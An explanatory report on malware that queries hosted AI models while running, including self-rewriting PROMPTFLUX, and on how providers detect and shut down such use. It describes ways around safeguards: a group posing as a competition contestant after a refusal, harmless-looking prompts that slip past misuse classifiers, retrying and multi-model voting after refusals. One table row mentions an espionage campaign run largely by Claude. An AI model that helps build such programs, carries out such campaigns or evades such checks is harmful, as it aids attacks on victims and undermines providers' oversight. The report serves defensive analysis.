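# Detecting and limiting software that uses hosted AI models to rewrite its own code

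## How a program can use a hosted model to change its own code

Large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code on request, mostly run in data centres. A hosted model runs on a company's machines, and customers use it over the internet. The provider is the company that runs the model and controls customers' accounts. The best-known providers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some people use a hosted model by typing into a chat window, but many of its users are programs that send requests through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for messages between pieces of software.

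Since 2025, security researchers have described a small number of programs that request code from a hosted model while running and use the reply to replace or extend themselves. Most are malware, software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, and most of that malware is experimental. The model's provider is well placed to interfere, because the program can't get new code without the model. But the provider first has to distinguish the program from its other customers, and it has little evidence to use except the requests.

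### What a request contains

A request is a structured text message preceded by a few header lines. Anthropic's *API overview* lists the headers for its Claude models: a credential, the API version, the content format and, in some cases, the ID of a workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's account. The credential is usually an API key, a secret string that the program sends with each request to tie it to an account.

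Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* requires only the conversation so far in the body of a request, which for a single question is just the question. The client (the program that sends the request) may add standing instructions, a cap on the length of the reply, a setting for how much the wording varies, and thresholds for blocking unsafe content. The response contains the generated text, the reason generation stopped, safety ratings and a count of tokens, which are the fragments of text that models process and produce. A token is about four characters of English, so a script of 8,000 characters is roughly 2,000 tokens.

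The model keeps no memory between requests. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that the client sends the full history every time, and that the earlier replies in it need not have come from the model. The provider therefore sees only the client's account of the conversation. The role labels in that history don't prove who wrote each message either. Google Cloud defines the role "user" as a message from a real person, but the only other value is "model", so messages from a program running unattended are also labeled "user".

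### One cycle of a self-rewriting program

A self-rewriting program asks a model for new versions of its own code and then runs them. One round goes like this:

1. The program reads its own source code. For a script this is easy, because the file on disk is plain text. A compiled program consists of machine instructions and would have to carry a copy of its source along.
2. It puts that text into a request, adds an instruction that its author wrote in advance, and sends both with an API key.
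3. The model generates a new version, which the provider returns as text. So far nothing has run.
4. The program saves the text as a file, in place of the old version or next to it.
5. The new version starts, immediately or when the machine next boots, and after some interval goes back to step 1.

The usual example is PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) classes as experimental. One variant asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour.

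The loop is fragile because each version must contain the key, the instruction and the routine that sends the next request. If the model drops one of these, or introduces an error that stops the script from running, that version cannot produce another. The loop also leaves evidence, because a copy that spreads to another machine takes the key with it.

### Older self-changing malware, runtime code generation and self-rewriting

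Programs altered their own code long before AI models could write code. Polymorphic malware encrypts its main body and uses a built-in routine to give each copy a different decryptor. The first known example, a virus called 1260, dates from 1990. The decrypted body is the same in every copy, so antivirus software can let a suspect file unpack itself in an isolated environment and inspect the decrypted code. Metamorphic malware rewrites the whole program, including the rewriting routine, by swapping instructions for equivalent ones or changing their order. Both types contain all the code they need to change themselves, so they send no requests that a model provider could detect.

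In runtime code generation, a running program requests code from a model, whether or not that code replaces the program itself. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025, works this way. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), it requested one-line Windows commands from an AI model, ran them to collect documents and system information, and sent off the results. The program did not rewrite itself. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a family of malware samples that also don't rewrite themselves. HONESTCUE requests the source code for its second stage, compiles the reply in memory and runs it, and that code downloads more malware.

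Self-rewriting is a narrow case of runtime code generation in which a program sends its own source to the model and receives a replacement. Most programs that generate code at runtime do not modify themselves. Published accounts do not always distinguish the two. The 2025 tracker puts PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL under one heading, "just-in-time" AI, and describes the goal of PROMPTFLUX's author as a "metamorphic script", although the rewriting happens on Google's servers. The 2026 edition distinguishes a program that uses a model to update itself from one that uses it to produce a separate stage. The difference matters to a provider because a self-rewriting program has to submit its source, whereas other runtime code generation may need only a sentence or two describing an ordinary task.

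Lawful software also does all of this. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, patches its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor, and software companies scramble their products' code to hinder copying and reverse engineering. Data-analysis tools request a short script from a model and run it on the user's spreadsheet. Some coding agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out software work, edit their own source code with their developers' knowledge.

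### What the provider sees

A provider can identify the account behind a request more reliably than anything else about it. Anthropic's system links each API key to an organisation and usually a workspace, and gives every request a unique identifier. The account record shows who opened the account, who is not always the person sending the request. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, probably used stolen credentials, in which case its requests appeared under the victims' accounts.

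The provider may also have technical data linked to the account. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) lists billing history, the token count of each prompt and response, triggered safety filters, authentication details and, possibly, device identifiers and IP addresses (the network addresses from which requests arrive). The provider uses its own clock to time requests. An IP address locates a connection, often only that of an office network or a relay, and reveals little about the machine behind it.

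The model has to process both the prompt and the reply, so automated filters can score them as they pass. These filters, called misuse classifiers, look for signs of prohibited use in requests or replies. Whether anyone can access the content later depends on the service and the contract, as shown by the published rules in Google's *Abuse monitoring* and those of OpenAI and Google Cloud.

| Service | Content stored for abuse monitoring | Period | Exceptions |
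|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API (Google) | Prompts, added context and output | 55 days | None listed |
| OpenAI API | Logs that may include prompts, replies and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default | Approved customers can have content excluded |
| Google Cloud, most models | Prompts, once a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default; others can apply |
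| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable | All prompts and replies | Up to 30 days | Opting out may not be possible |

The last row involves two companies. Google Cloud sells access to Anthropic's models, and customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there must agree to share their prompts and the model's replies with Anthropic. Without such an agreement, a company whose model runs on another firm's platform might have to rely on that firm's logs.

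The gaps in the provider's records matter more for self-rewriting programs. Google Cloud's list of request fields has no entry for the program or process that sent the request, or the machine it ran on. A client can attach labels, but it writes them itself. No field records what happened to the reply either, so the provider's records would look the same whether a developer read the code and discarded it or a script saved it and ran it within a second.

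Two features are partial exceptions. With function calling, the model proposes an action, and the client carries it out and reports the result in its next request. The report suggests that the action was executed, but the provider has to rely on the client's account, and a program that only requests source code doesn't need to report anything. OpenAI also offers containers that run generated code on hosted infrastructure. The provider at least hosts that execution, but a program trying to replace a file on its own machine still has to do so locally.

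Investigators who recover the program can read the key, the instruction and the code that runs the reply in one file. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different API keys. The researchers still had to examine the embedded prompts for malicious intent, because many harmless programs also contain keys.

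### Four questions in sequence

A provider that wants to act against self-rewriting malware has to answer four questions, and they get harder as they go.

1. Is the client automated?
2. Is it asking for code to be rewritten?
3. Is that code the client's own?
4. Is the use harmful?

It is easy to establish that requests are automated, but this does little to identify software that rewrites its own code, because APIs are made for programs to use. Evenly spaced requests, identical wording and an instruction to return only code are all signs of a script, but thousands of ordinary products send requests with the same features.

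A classifier, or a person with access to the logs, can usually also tell from the request whether the client wants code rewritten, because a rewriting request contains both the old code and the instruction to change it. HONESTCUE's prompts ask for new code and include none to rewrite, so a provider that searched only for rewriting would miss it, along with most runtime code generation.

It is harder to tell whether a program is submitting its own code, because a request doesn't show where the code came from. If a developer pastes a script into an editor and asks for a cleaner version, the provider could receive the same text as if the script had sent itself with that instruction. One clue is that the submitted code may contain a call to the provider's own API, or even the key that authenticated the request. The PROMPTFLUX variant told the model to preserve exactly these parts. But code from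 a programmer debugging a small AI tool would match too if the key had been left in it. A better clue is a chain of requests, in which the reply to one comes back as the source code in the next, hour after hour, with no sign of a person in between. To detect a chain, the provider needs account-level monitoring, which judges a customer by many requests together instead of one at a time.

Account-level monitoring requires keeping content from one request to the next, which some customers' contracts rule out. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for these customers evaluated each interaction separately. It previewed an addition that looks for patterns across related requests without letting staff read them.

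Whether a reply will cause harm is the hardest thing to judge from the request, because the harm happens later, on somebody's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that HONESTCUE's fixed prompt is "not malicious in its own right", and that anyone who saw it without the malware would be unlikely to call it malicious. Whether a request is benign can also depend on who sends it. In a case from the 2025 tracker, a China-linked group asked Gemini for help against a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The group then presented itself as a contestant in a hacking competition and got useful answers. Google's analysts noted that the questions would have been benign from a real contestant.

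Some requests reveal their purpose. PROMPTFLUX explicitly asked for code to evade antivirus software, and a provider can act on such a request without finding out whose code it was. When a program's author states the purpose this clearly, the provider can therefore skip from the second question to the fourth. However, proof that a program is rewriting itself does not prove wrongdoing, because much lawful software does the same.

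### Detection, limits and identity checks

Providers can use detection, limits and identity checks. Detection uses misuse classifiers and account-level monitoring to try to answer the four questions from the traffic. Limits restrict an account regardless of the answers. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use in a given time, a spending cap limits how much money it can spend in that time, and key revocation cancels an API key so that every program using it loses access. Identity checks, or know-your-customer checks, establish who a customer is before or during access. They can help with the fourth question, where the meaning of a request often depends on who sent it.

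## What recovered malware shows about the requests such programs send

Malware that uses a hosted model often contains the model's name, the wording of the request and the API key in readable form, so researchers who recover the file can see most of what the provider would receive. The idea of such malware predates any known attack. In 2023 the security company HYAS demonstrated BlackMamba, a program that requested the code for its keystroke recorder from OpenAI every time it ran.

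The table covers six malware families that send requests to hosted models. Only PROMPTFLUX requests a new version of its own source code. The other five request separate pieces of code, commands, or a decision about what to do next.

| Program | Model | What it asks for | API key | How often it calls | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Code to evade antivirus software; in one variant, a rewrite of its whole source | In the script | At intervals; hourly in one variant | None known |
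| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Source code for a second stage | Not reported | Not reported | None known |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Windows commands | Disputed; probably stolen | Two fixed requests | Yes, in Ukraine |
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | Ransomware or remote-control code | In the program | When its operator picks an option | None known |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The next tap or swipe on a phone | In the app, replaceable remotely | At each step on the screen | No victims named |
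| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | The next action, from a short list | Added when the author builds the program | Up to four requests per decision | None confirmed |

### PROMPTFLUX

In early June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, a dropper written in the Windows scripting language VBScript. A dropper is a program that puts other software on a computer. PROMPTFLUX unpacks and runs a decoy installer to hide its activity, saves regenerated copies of itself in the folder of programs that Windows starts at boot, and tries to spread to removable drives and shared network folders.

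One version has a module called "Thinking Robot", which periodically requests VBScript code from Gemini to help it evade antivirus software. The API key is hard-coded in the script, which requests the model as "gemini-1.5-flash-latest". The "-latest" tag always selects the newest stable release, so the program would keep working after Google withdrew an older one. However, the tag covers only Gemini 1.5 releases, and Google has since retired that generation.

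This version does not rewrite itself, because its author had disabled the self-update function by commenting it out. The script saved Gemini's replies to a log file and included code to limit its calls to Gemini. The analysts took the unfinished features and the limit as signs that somebody was still developing or testing the program. They wrote that, in its current state, it showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network.

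The variant that requests an hourly rewrite is much closer to a working loop. It tells Gemini to keep the decoy installer, the key and the rewriting routine in each new version. One running copy would send 24 requests a day, too few for their volume to stand out. A hundred infected computers would send 2,400 a day with the same key, possibly from a hundred network addresses. That pattern is more distinctive, but an ordinary phone app with a key left in it also produces it.

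The loop probably would not have run for long. Gemini 1.5 Flash could return at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 32,000 characters, and the reply had to include the decoy installer as well as the code. Google's analysts did not publish the script's size, but an installer encoded as text is usually far longer than this limit. They also described no case of one generated version producing another.

Nobody has publicly linked PROMPTFLUX to a known group. Its filenames imitate a range of software installers, a practice the analysts associate with financially motivated criminals. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. The public evidence for malware that rewrites its own source through a hosted model consists of this one unfinished program.

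### Programs that request other code

HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group first observed in September 2025, requests its second stage from Gemini as a complete C# program. It compiles and runs the reply in memory, so antivirus software has no file of the generated code to scan on disk. The generated code then downloads more malware, which the developer had in some cases stored on the file servers of the chat service Discord.

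The published requests show why the analysts judged the wording harmless in itself. One is only for a program that prints a greeting, apparently as a test. The others describe downloading something from an address and running it, as a software updater does. All the samples came from a single VirusTotal account and differed slightly, which suggested that one person or a small group was checking which versions antivirus products would catch. The analysts thought the project was probably still a proof of concept.

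Google's reports conflict on whether HONESTCUE rewrites itself. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that HONESTCUE requests VBScript obfuscation techniques in order to modify itself, which would make it a second self-rewriting program. The February report, which examines the samples at length and reproduces the requests, contrasts HONESTCUE with malware that uses a model to update itself. The May sentence closely follows the November 2025 report's wording about PROMPTFLUX, and a table in the May report lists HONESTCUE under payload generation. The most likely explanation is an editing mistake, and the February account is more reliable.

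PROMPTSTEAL is the only program in the table with confirmed use in an attack. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, calls it LAMEHUG. According to *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, CERT-UA identified it in July 2025 in phishing emails to Ukrainian government officials. The Hacker News (2025) reported that CERT-UA linked it to APT28 with only medium confidence. Google's analysts made the same link without that reservation and said PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware they had observed querying a language model in live operations.

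PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image generator. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a script that produces images from the user's descriptions through Hugging Face, a platform for publishing and running AI models, while a separate thread sends the malicious requests. The thread sends them to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two requests have fixed wording. One is for commands that collect details of the computer and its network, and the other is for commands that copy the user's documents into one folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs the reply without checking it.

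The attackers seem to have gained little from using the model. eSecurity Planet's *APT28’s Toolkit* quotes Süleyman Özarslan, a co-founder of the security company Picus, calling the program "arguably the most inefficient malware design I've seen in years". The commands are basic, and the attackers could have written them into the program. Using a model varies the commands a little from run to run, but it also makes the program fail whenever Hugging Face refuses the request or the token stops working.

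Researchers also disagree about how PROMPTSTEAL got access. Google's analysts thought it probably used stolen API tokens, which are Hugging Face's equivalent of API keys. The security company Cato Networks counted about 270 tokens, as The Hacker News reported. But Fishbein (2026) wrote in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* that nobody had observed an embedded key, and that anyone can get a free Hugging Face token without a payment card. The conflicting reports may be based on different samples. If the attackers opened free accounts, Hugging Face's records might lead only to disposable email addresses.

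MalTerminal is older but was discovered later. The Hacker News (2025) described it as a Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for payment, or a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely, depending on which a person selects. SentinelOne, whose researchers found the program, concluded that it was written before early November 2023 because it calls an OpenAI address that the company retired then. That would place it within about eight months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, though a programmer could have copied the outdated address from old sample code. SentinelOne found no sign that anyone had deployed MalTerminal, and thought it might be a demonstration or a tool for authorised security testing. The related scripts included a scanner that uses GPT to check whether a piece of code is malicious.

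### Programs that request decisions

PROMPTSPY runs on Android phones and gives an attacker lasting access to them. The security company ESET discovered it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group later analyzed it in more detail. The program converts the contents of the screen into structured text and sends it to Gemini. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap, and its position on the screen, and the program performs it. According to the first published analysis, PROMPTSPY used this to keep itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps. Google's analysts found that the goal comes from a separate part of the program, so the same routine could be used for other goals.

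PROMPTSPY starts with a built-in Gemini key, but its operators can replace the key remotely without reinstalling the app. They can also change the server through which they view the phone. Google's analysts saw this as a sign that the developers expected defenders to take countermeasures. Because the key can be replaced, a recovered copy may contain one that the operators no longer use.

CLOSEDQUORUM, which targets passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, sends its requests to several companies. Fetterman (2026) analysed it in *The Closed Quorum* for Talos, Cisco's security research group. Most malware of this kind waits for orders from a server that the attacker runs. CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four models in turn, counts their answers as votes and carries out the action with the most votes.

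Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) explains how the malware has several AI models vote on what it does next. The options include stealing credentials, hiding code inside another process and making the malware survive a restart. The sample contained no code for a fourth option, to move. DeepSeek's vote breaks ties. If one model refuses, the remaining votes can still decide, and if all the models fail, the program sleeps and tries again. Fetterman listed refusals, rate limits and malformed replies among the program's weaknesses.

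Nobody has seen the whole system work. The publicly distributed build contains placeholder keys and a dummy address for its reports, so Fetterman worked out the decision loop by reading the code. Development builds show that the developer inserts real keys when compiling. Talos connected the developer to 2025 posts on payment card fraud forums, which suggests criminal intent, but it could not confirm any deployment.

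Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two more programs, both of which call OpenAI models. One is a dropper that sends GPT-4 a survey of the computer, including its running processes and security software, asks whether it is safe to install its payload, and proceeds only if the answer is yes. The dropper's log contains two replies advising against installation, one citing a lack of data and the other the presence of a monitoring tool.

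The other is a data stealer that gains almost nothing from using GPT-3.5 Turbo. It requests the names of evasion and obfuscation techniques and writes them to a log without applying them. It also requests a pause length, from one to five seconds, and a reassuring sentence to attach to the stolen data. Unit 42 called this "AI theater" and noted that the requests add noise that defenders are likely to notice.

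### What a provider could recognise

In these cases, the wording of a request seems a poor guide to the harm it does. The data stealer sends a request about avoiding detection, which a misuse classifier might well flag, but never uses the response. HONESTCUE requests an ordinary download routine, which becomes the working part of its attack. PROMPTSTEAL's two requests could come from a system administrator making an inventory or a backup. A classifier is more likely to catch the GPT-4 dropper, because its author, like PROMPTFLUX's, stated the purpose in the prompt.

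Most of this malware also contains a prompt written in advance, so each copy sends the same text or the same template with local details filled in. Once someone recovers a sample, the provider can search for that text in new requests and any logs it has kept. For PROMPTSTEAL, such a search could have linked about 270 API tokens that had no other visible connection. Before anyone finds a sample, repeated text is much weaker evidence of malware, because many lawful products also send it.

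The text that PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant submits would change with every successful rewrite, but the instruction, the key and the demand to preserve both would stay the same, so a provider could still match those parts. A provider could also look for a chain in which each reply comes back as the source code in the next request, but no published sample shows one.

The account that sends a request sometimes misleads the provider about who is behind it. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' credentials, among the programs attackers have used in real operations. It prompts whatever AI command-line tools it finds on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. The provider then receives a request from a genuine customer's account, sent by the customer's own software from the usual machine. CLOSEDQUORUM poses a different difficulty, because each of the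 four companies sees only the requests for its own vote. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, runs its model locally and sends nothing to a provider.

### How researchers find samples

A program that calls a commercial model usually has to carry an API key and a prompt, so researchers at SentinelOne searched VirusTotal for both. API keys have recognisable formats (OpenAI's, for example, contain a fixed encoded identifier), so the researchers wrote pattern-matching rules for several providers' keys. They separately looked for text structured like a prompt, then used a small language model to score the prompts for malicious intent.

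A key alone was weak evidence that a file was malicious. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, reported that most of the 7,000 or so matching files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside. The search for prompts was more productive, finding MalTerminal as well as tools for finding people's personal details, assistants for security testing, and programs for planting vulnerabilities in code. Many of these have both lawful and criminal uses, and the file doesn't show which its author intended.

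A later search by Fishbein and a colleague supports the same conclusion. They found 647 unique keys in 659 files, at least 65% of which were Android apps. About 62% of the keys were for Gemini. About 99.5% of the keys no longer worked when the researchers tested them, and the few that did all appeared to be mistakes by app developers. A few of the files were malicious, including password-stealing tools and a backdoor called SolarMarker, but the presence of a key didn't show that any of them called a model. One Windows file held keys for three services, which Fishbein thought were more likely stolen from a developer's computer than part of the program's design.

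*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a more general search toolkit from Talos. CAIRN works from metadata that a scanning service has already recorded, meaning text strings, observed behaviour and antivirus labels, and never downloads or runs the suspect file. Up to 24 filters pick out candidates, such as files that contain the address of a model provider or text aimed at AI-based malware scanners. CAIRN sorts its findings into three tiers by strength of evidence. The lowest tier means only that the file contains traces of AI use, the middle tier adds behaviour suggesting that the program actually uses AI, and the highest requires a match with a known malware family. Analysts can also link files by who submitted them or which provider they call. CLOSEDQUORUM is the first CAIRN find that Talos has described in detail.

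All these searches are more likely to find malware written by careless authors. A search for embedded keys misses programs that don't contain one, and no search of a scanning service can find a program that nobody has uploaded to it. The known samples are therefore probably cruder, on average, than those that haven't been found.

### Detection on the victim's network

The owner of an infected computer can see things the provider can't, especially which program sent a request and what it did afterwards. Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes a rule for PROMPTSTEAL that raises an alert when an unusual Python program contacts Hugging Face. It also recommends checking whether the machine then runs a burst of commands that list system information and copy files. The first check depends on such traffic being rare, so it works less well in a company whose staff build AI tools, where Python programs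 contact Hugging Face all day.

Talos therefore advises against relying on blocked addresses. Decipher reports that many lawful programs contact one of the services that CLOSEDQUORUM uses. Far fewer contact several of them while also reading Windows's stored credentials or inserting code into other processes. A rule that requires such a combination should raise fewer false alarms, but it takes effect later, when the attack is already under way.

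Malware can send traffic that looks like requests to an AI model without using one. Akamai, which sells network and security services, found a remote-control program that sends its messages to a web address ending in the same path as OpenAI's chat service. The attackers had rented the server from the Chinese cloud company Tencent. The messages contained only encoded data, with no model name, conversation or API key. Akamai compared them with traffic from 151 real endpoints among its customers, all of which roughly followed the usual format. It recommended checking for missing fields and unfamiliar domains. AI providers could not have detected this program because it sent them nothing.

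Microsoft (2025) described SesameOp, a backdoor for long-term espionage that used OpenAI's Assistants API to store and relay commands. A network rule would correctly report that an unexpected program was contacting OpenAI, but it would be wrong to infer that the program was using a model to write its code.

### What samples leave out

Nobody can tell from samples how many such programs exist, and the totals depend heavily on what researchers count. Arctic Wolf, another security company, used broad rules for signs of AI and matched more than 22,000 files between February 2025 and February 2026. Many of those rules detect malware that someone wrote with a chatbot's help, which may never contact a model once it is running.

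The number of samples is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 checked how many of 405 samples with some connection to AI had appeared on customers' computers. Only 12 (3%) had. The rest were mostly demonstrations, files from security tests, and ordinary malware with an AI-related name. The 12 belonged to five families, including a fake recipe app and ransomware probably written with AI help. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of them as calling a model while running.

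That result is good evidence that AI-related malware rarely reached Palo Alto Networks' customers in early 2025, but weak evidence about late 2026. The data from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025. Google's analysts identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL only in the last month of that period, and HONESTCUE and CLOSEDQUORUM became known after it. The data also cover only computers running Palo Alto Networks' software, which government offices in Ukraine may or may not have used.

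Samples also contain very little information about what happened at the provider. PROMPTFLUX's code includes the instruction to rewrite the script every hour, but investigators can't tell from it how many copies ran, how often Gemini refused, or whether or when a classifier flagged the requests. If they recovered the log file that PROMPTFLUX keeps, they could answer part of this for a single computer. The rest is in the provider's records. Google holds those records, but its analysts' reports on PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE don't give request counts or say whether Google noticed the traffic before it had the malware.

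## What providers report having detected and shut down

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all closed accounts behind automated misuse, and the published descriptions sometimes explain how the misuse was discovered. No provider claims in them to have first noticed a self-rewriting program, or any other malware that requests code while running, in its API traffic. When the descriptions name a source for such malware, it is a recovered sample or an outside security company. Traffic patterns have mainly revealed clients that send thousands or millions of requests to copy the model.

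| Case | Provider | How it came to light | Published response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google | Not stated; the analysis rests on samples | Assets disabled; classifiers and model strengthened |
| HONESTCUE | Google | Malware samples | None specific to it |
| PROMPTSPY | Google | ESET found it | Assets disabled |
| SesameOp | OpenAI | Microsoft's investigation of a break-in | API key and account disabled |
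| TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group | Google | Not stated; some requests triggered safety responses | Assets disabled; wider campaign disrupted |
| APT45, a North Korean state group | Google | Not stated | None specific to it |
| Extraction of Gemini's reasoning | Google | Google's systems recognised it in real time | Reasoning protected |
| Extraction of Claude's abilities | Anthropic | Traffic patterns and links between accounts | New detection tools; stricter verification |
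| Espionage campaign run largely by Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's own threat intelligence team | Accounts banned; victims notified |

### Malware that calls a model

Google Threat Intelligence Group could have learned everything it published about PROMPTFLUX's behaviour from the samples alone. Google may still have spotted the traffic first without saying so, because a provider has good reason to keep its detection methods secret. But in June 2025, the month it identified PROMPTFLUX, the group also identified PROMPTSTEAL, which doesn't use Gemini, so Google's analysts can evidently find this kind of malware without Gemini's logs.

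Google disabled the "assets" behind PROMPTFLUX, apparently accounts and cloud projects. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, then used the findings to strengthen the misuse classifiers and the model, so that Gemini would refuse to help with such attacks. Google published no test of the change. It probably works best on prompts that openly ask for ways around antivirus software, and less well on harmless-looking ones like HONESTCUE's. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentioned no disabled accounts in its February 2026 report on HONESTCUE.

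Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Google had disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY, which ESET had found first. Disabling an API key may only interrupt the operators, because they can send their program a new one. Google's security software for Android, Google Play Protect, also blocks the known versions, whatever key they use. It is on by default on Android phones with Google's services. Most providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would have needed another company's help to do the same.

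Press coverage of the two later editions of Google's series mentions no malware that Google first noticed in API traffic. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises the September edition, which deals mostly with state groups, stolen AI accounts and attacks on software suppliers. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) covers the November edition, which is mainly about attack tools in which a planning model distributes work among other AI agents. The article does not describe how Google detects these tools.

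In one case from the September edition, attackers used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. An investigation that starts when somebody uploads a suspicious file would probably have finished too late to stop the theft. Monitoring live requests might have stopped it, if the provider had recognised what the requests were for.

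### SesameOp and the key OpenAI disabled

The best-documented shutdown of a malicious program's account began with the investigation of a break-in. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), the company's incident response team was investigating an organisation's network in July 2025 after attackers had been inside it for several months. The team found that the attackers had altered Microsoft programming tools to load malicious libraries. The investigators then searched for other tools loading unusual libraries and found SesameOp, a backdoor with an OpenAI API key in its configuration.

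Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified and disabled a key and an account that it believed the attackers had used. The two companies then investigated the misuse together. OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any of its models.

SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants, only to pass encrypted commands and results, so a misuse classifier would have had no prompts or model replies to score. Account-level monitoring might have flagged an account that kept storing unreadable messages without ever requesting a model's reply, but OpenAI would have needed a specific rule for that pattern.

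SesameOp is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI can recognise programs that request code, but better evidence about cooperation between the two companies. Microsoft could see the program but not the account's records. OpenAI had those records but apparently had no reason to look at them until the key linked them to the program. Microsoft did not report how long the key had been in use, so the delay between the first malicious call and the shutdown is unknown.

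### Attackers who revealed themselves in their requests

Most of the misuse in Google's reports involves people asking Gemini for help, but these cases still show what a provider can learn from the content of a request.

The most relevant case involves TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group also known as MuddyWater. Its members asked Gemini for help with malware, sometimes posing as students with a final project, and some requests triggered safety responses. They also submitted a script for controlling infected computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the script contained the domain of the group's control server and the key to its encrypted messages. Google disabled the group's assets and used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

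A self-rewriting program would repeat this mistake on every cycle, because it has to send the provider its own source code, including any server address or password in it. The author could keep such details in a separate file, but then the program would no longer be self-contained. The details only help the provider if someone there looks at them or software extracts them automatically. The Iranian case doesn't establish that Google routinely does either. Google's analysts did not say whether the safety responses led them to the group or they were already watching its accounts.

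An attacker may still have access to a model after it refuses a request. UNC795, a group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that this activity triggered safety systems and that Gemini refused to create anything that violated its policies. Google eventually disabled the group's assets, but until then the group seems to have kept using Gemini for tasks that didn't trigger those systems. A program whose requests vary could similarly retry until one passes.

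In another case, the evidence of harm came from outside the API. A group that Google calls UNC6418 asked Gemini to find account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google's analysts saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign directed at Ukraine and the defence sector. A sales team could also use a list of email addresses, but Google could tell what this one was for because its threat analysts track attacks as well as Gemini's use. A company offering only a model would not have that advantage.

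Google's investigators also examined Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. They found that the toolkit ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled every account and project it could link to the toolkit. The advertisements on criminal forums gave investigators a lead before they looked at any account, but Google did not explain how it linked the toolkit to the accounts.

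### Campaigns to copy a model

Providers have written more openly about traffic patterns in cases of model extraction, also called distillation, in which someone sends a hosted model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers often do this lawfully with their own models, but Google and Anthropic forbid customers from copying their models without permission.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini disclose its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The questions covered so many tasks that the analysts thought the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time, while the automated client was still sending requests, and protected the reasoning. It did not say how many prompts it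 had answered by then or what its systems had recognised.

The campaigns have since grown. Mitchell reported that by September 2026 some campaigns against Google's models involved more than 100 million prompts, and that the attackers hid their origin behind proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts. Google now also uses defences that make its models' answers less useful for training a copy. This is less severe than closing an account, but it has no obvious equivalent for malware, which needs only one working reply.

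Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives more detail on how the company identified the extractors. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. In Moonshot's case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and for some of the campaigns, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same behaviour.

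MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Observing a shift like that depends on continuous account-level monitoring.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the account. The same article uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy Anthropic supports, and it includes no data that would let an outsider check the attributions. The method it describes is more credible than the totals, because the method relies on ordinary techniques for linking accounts.

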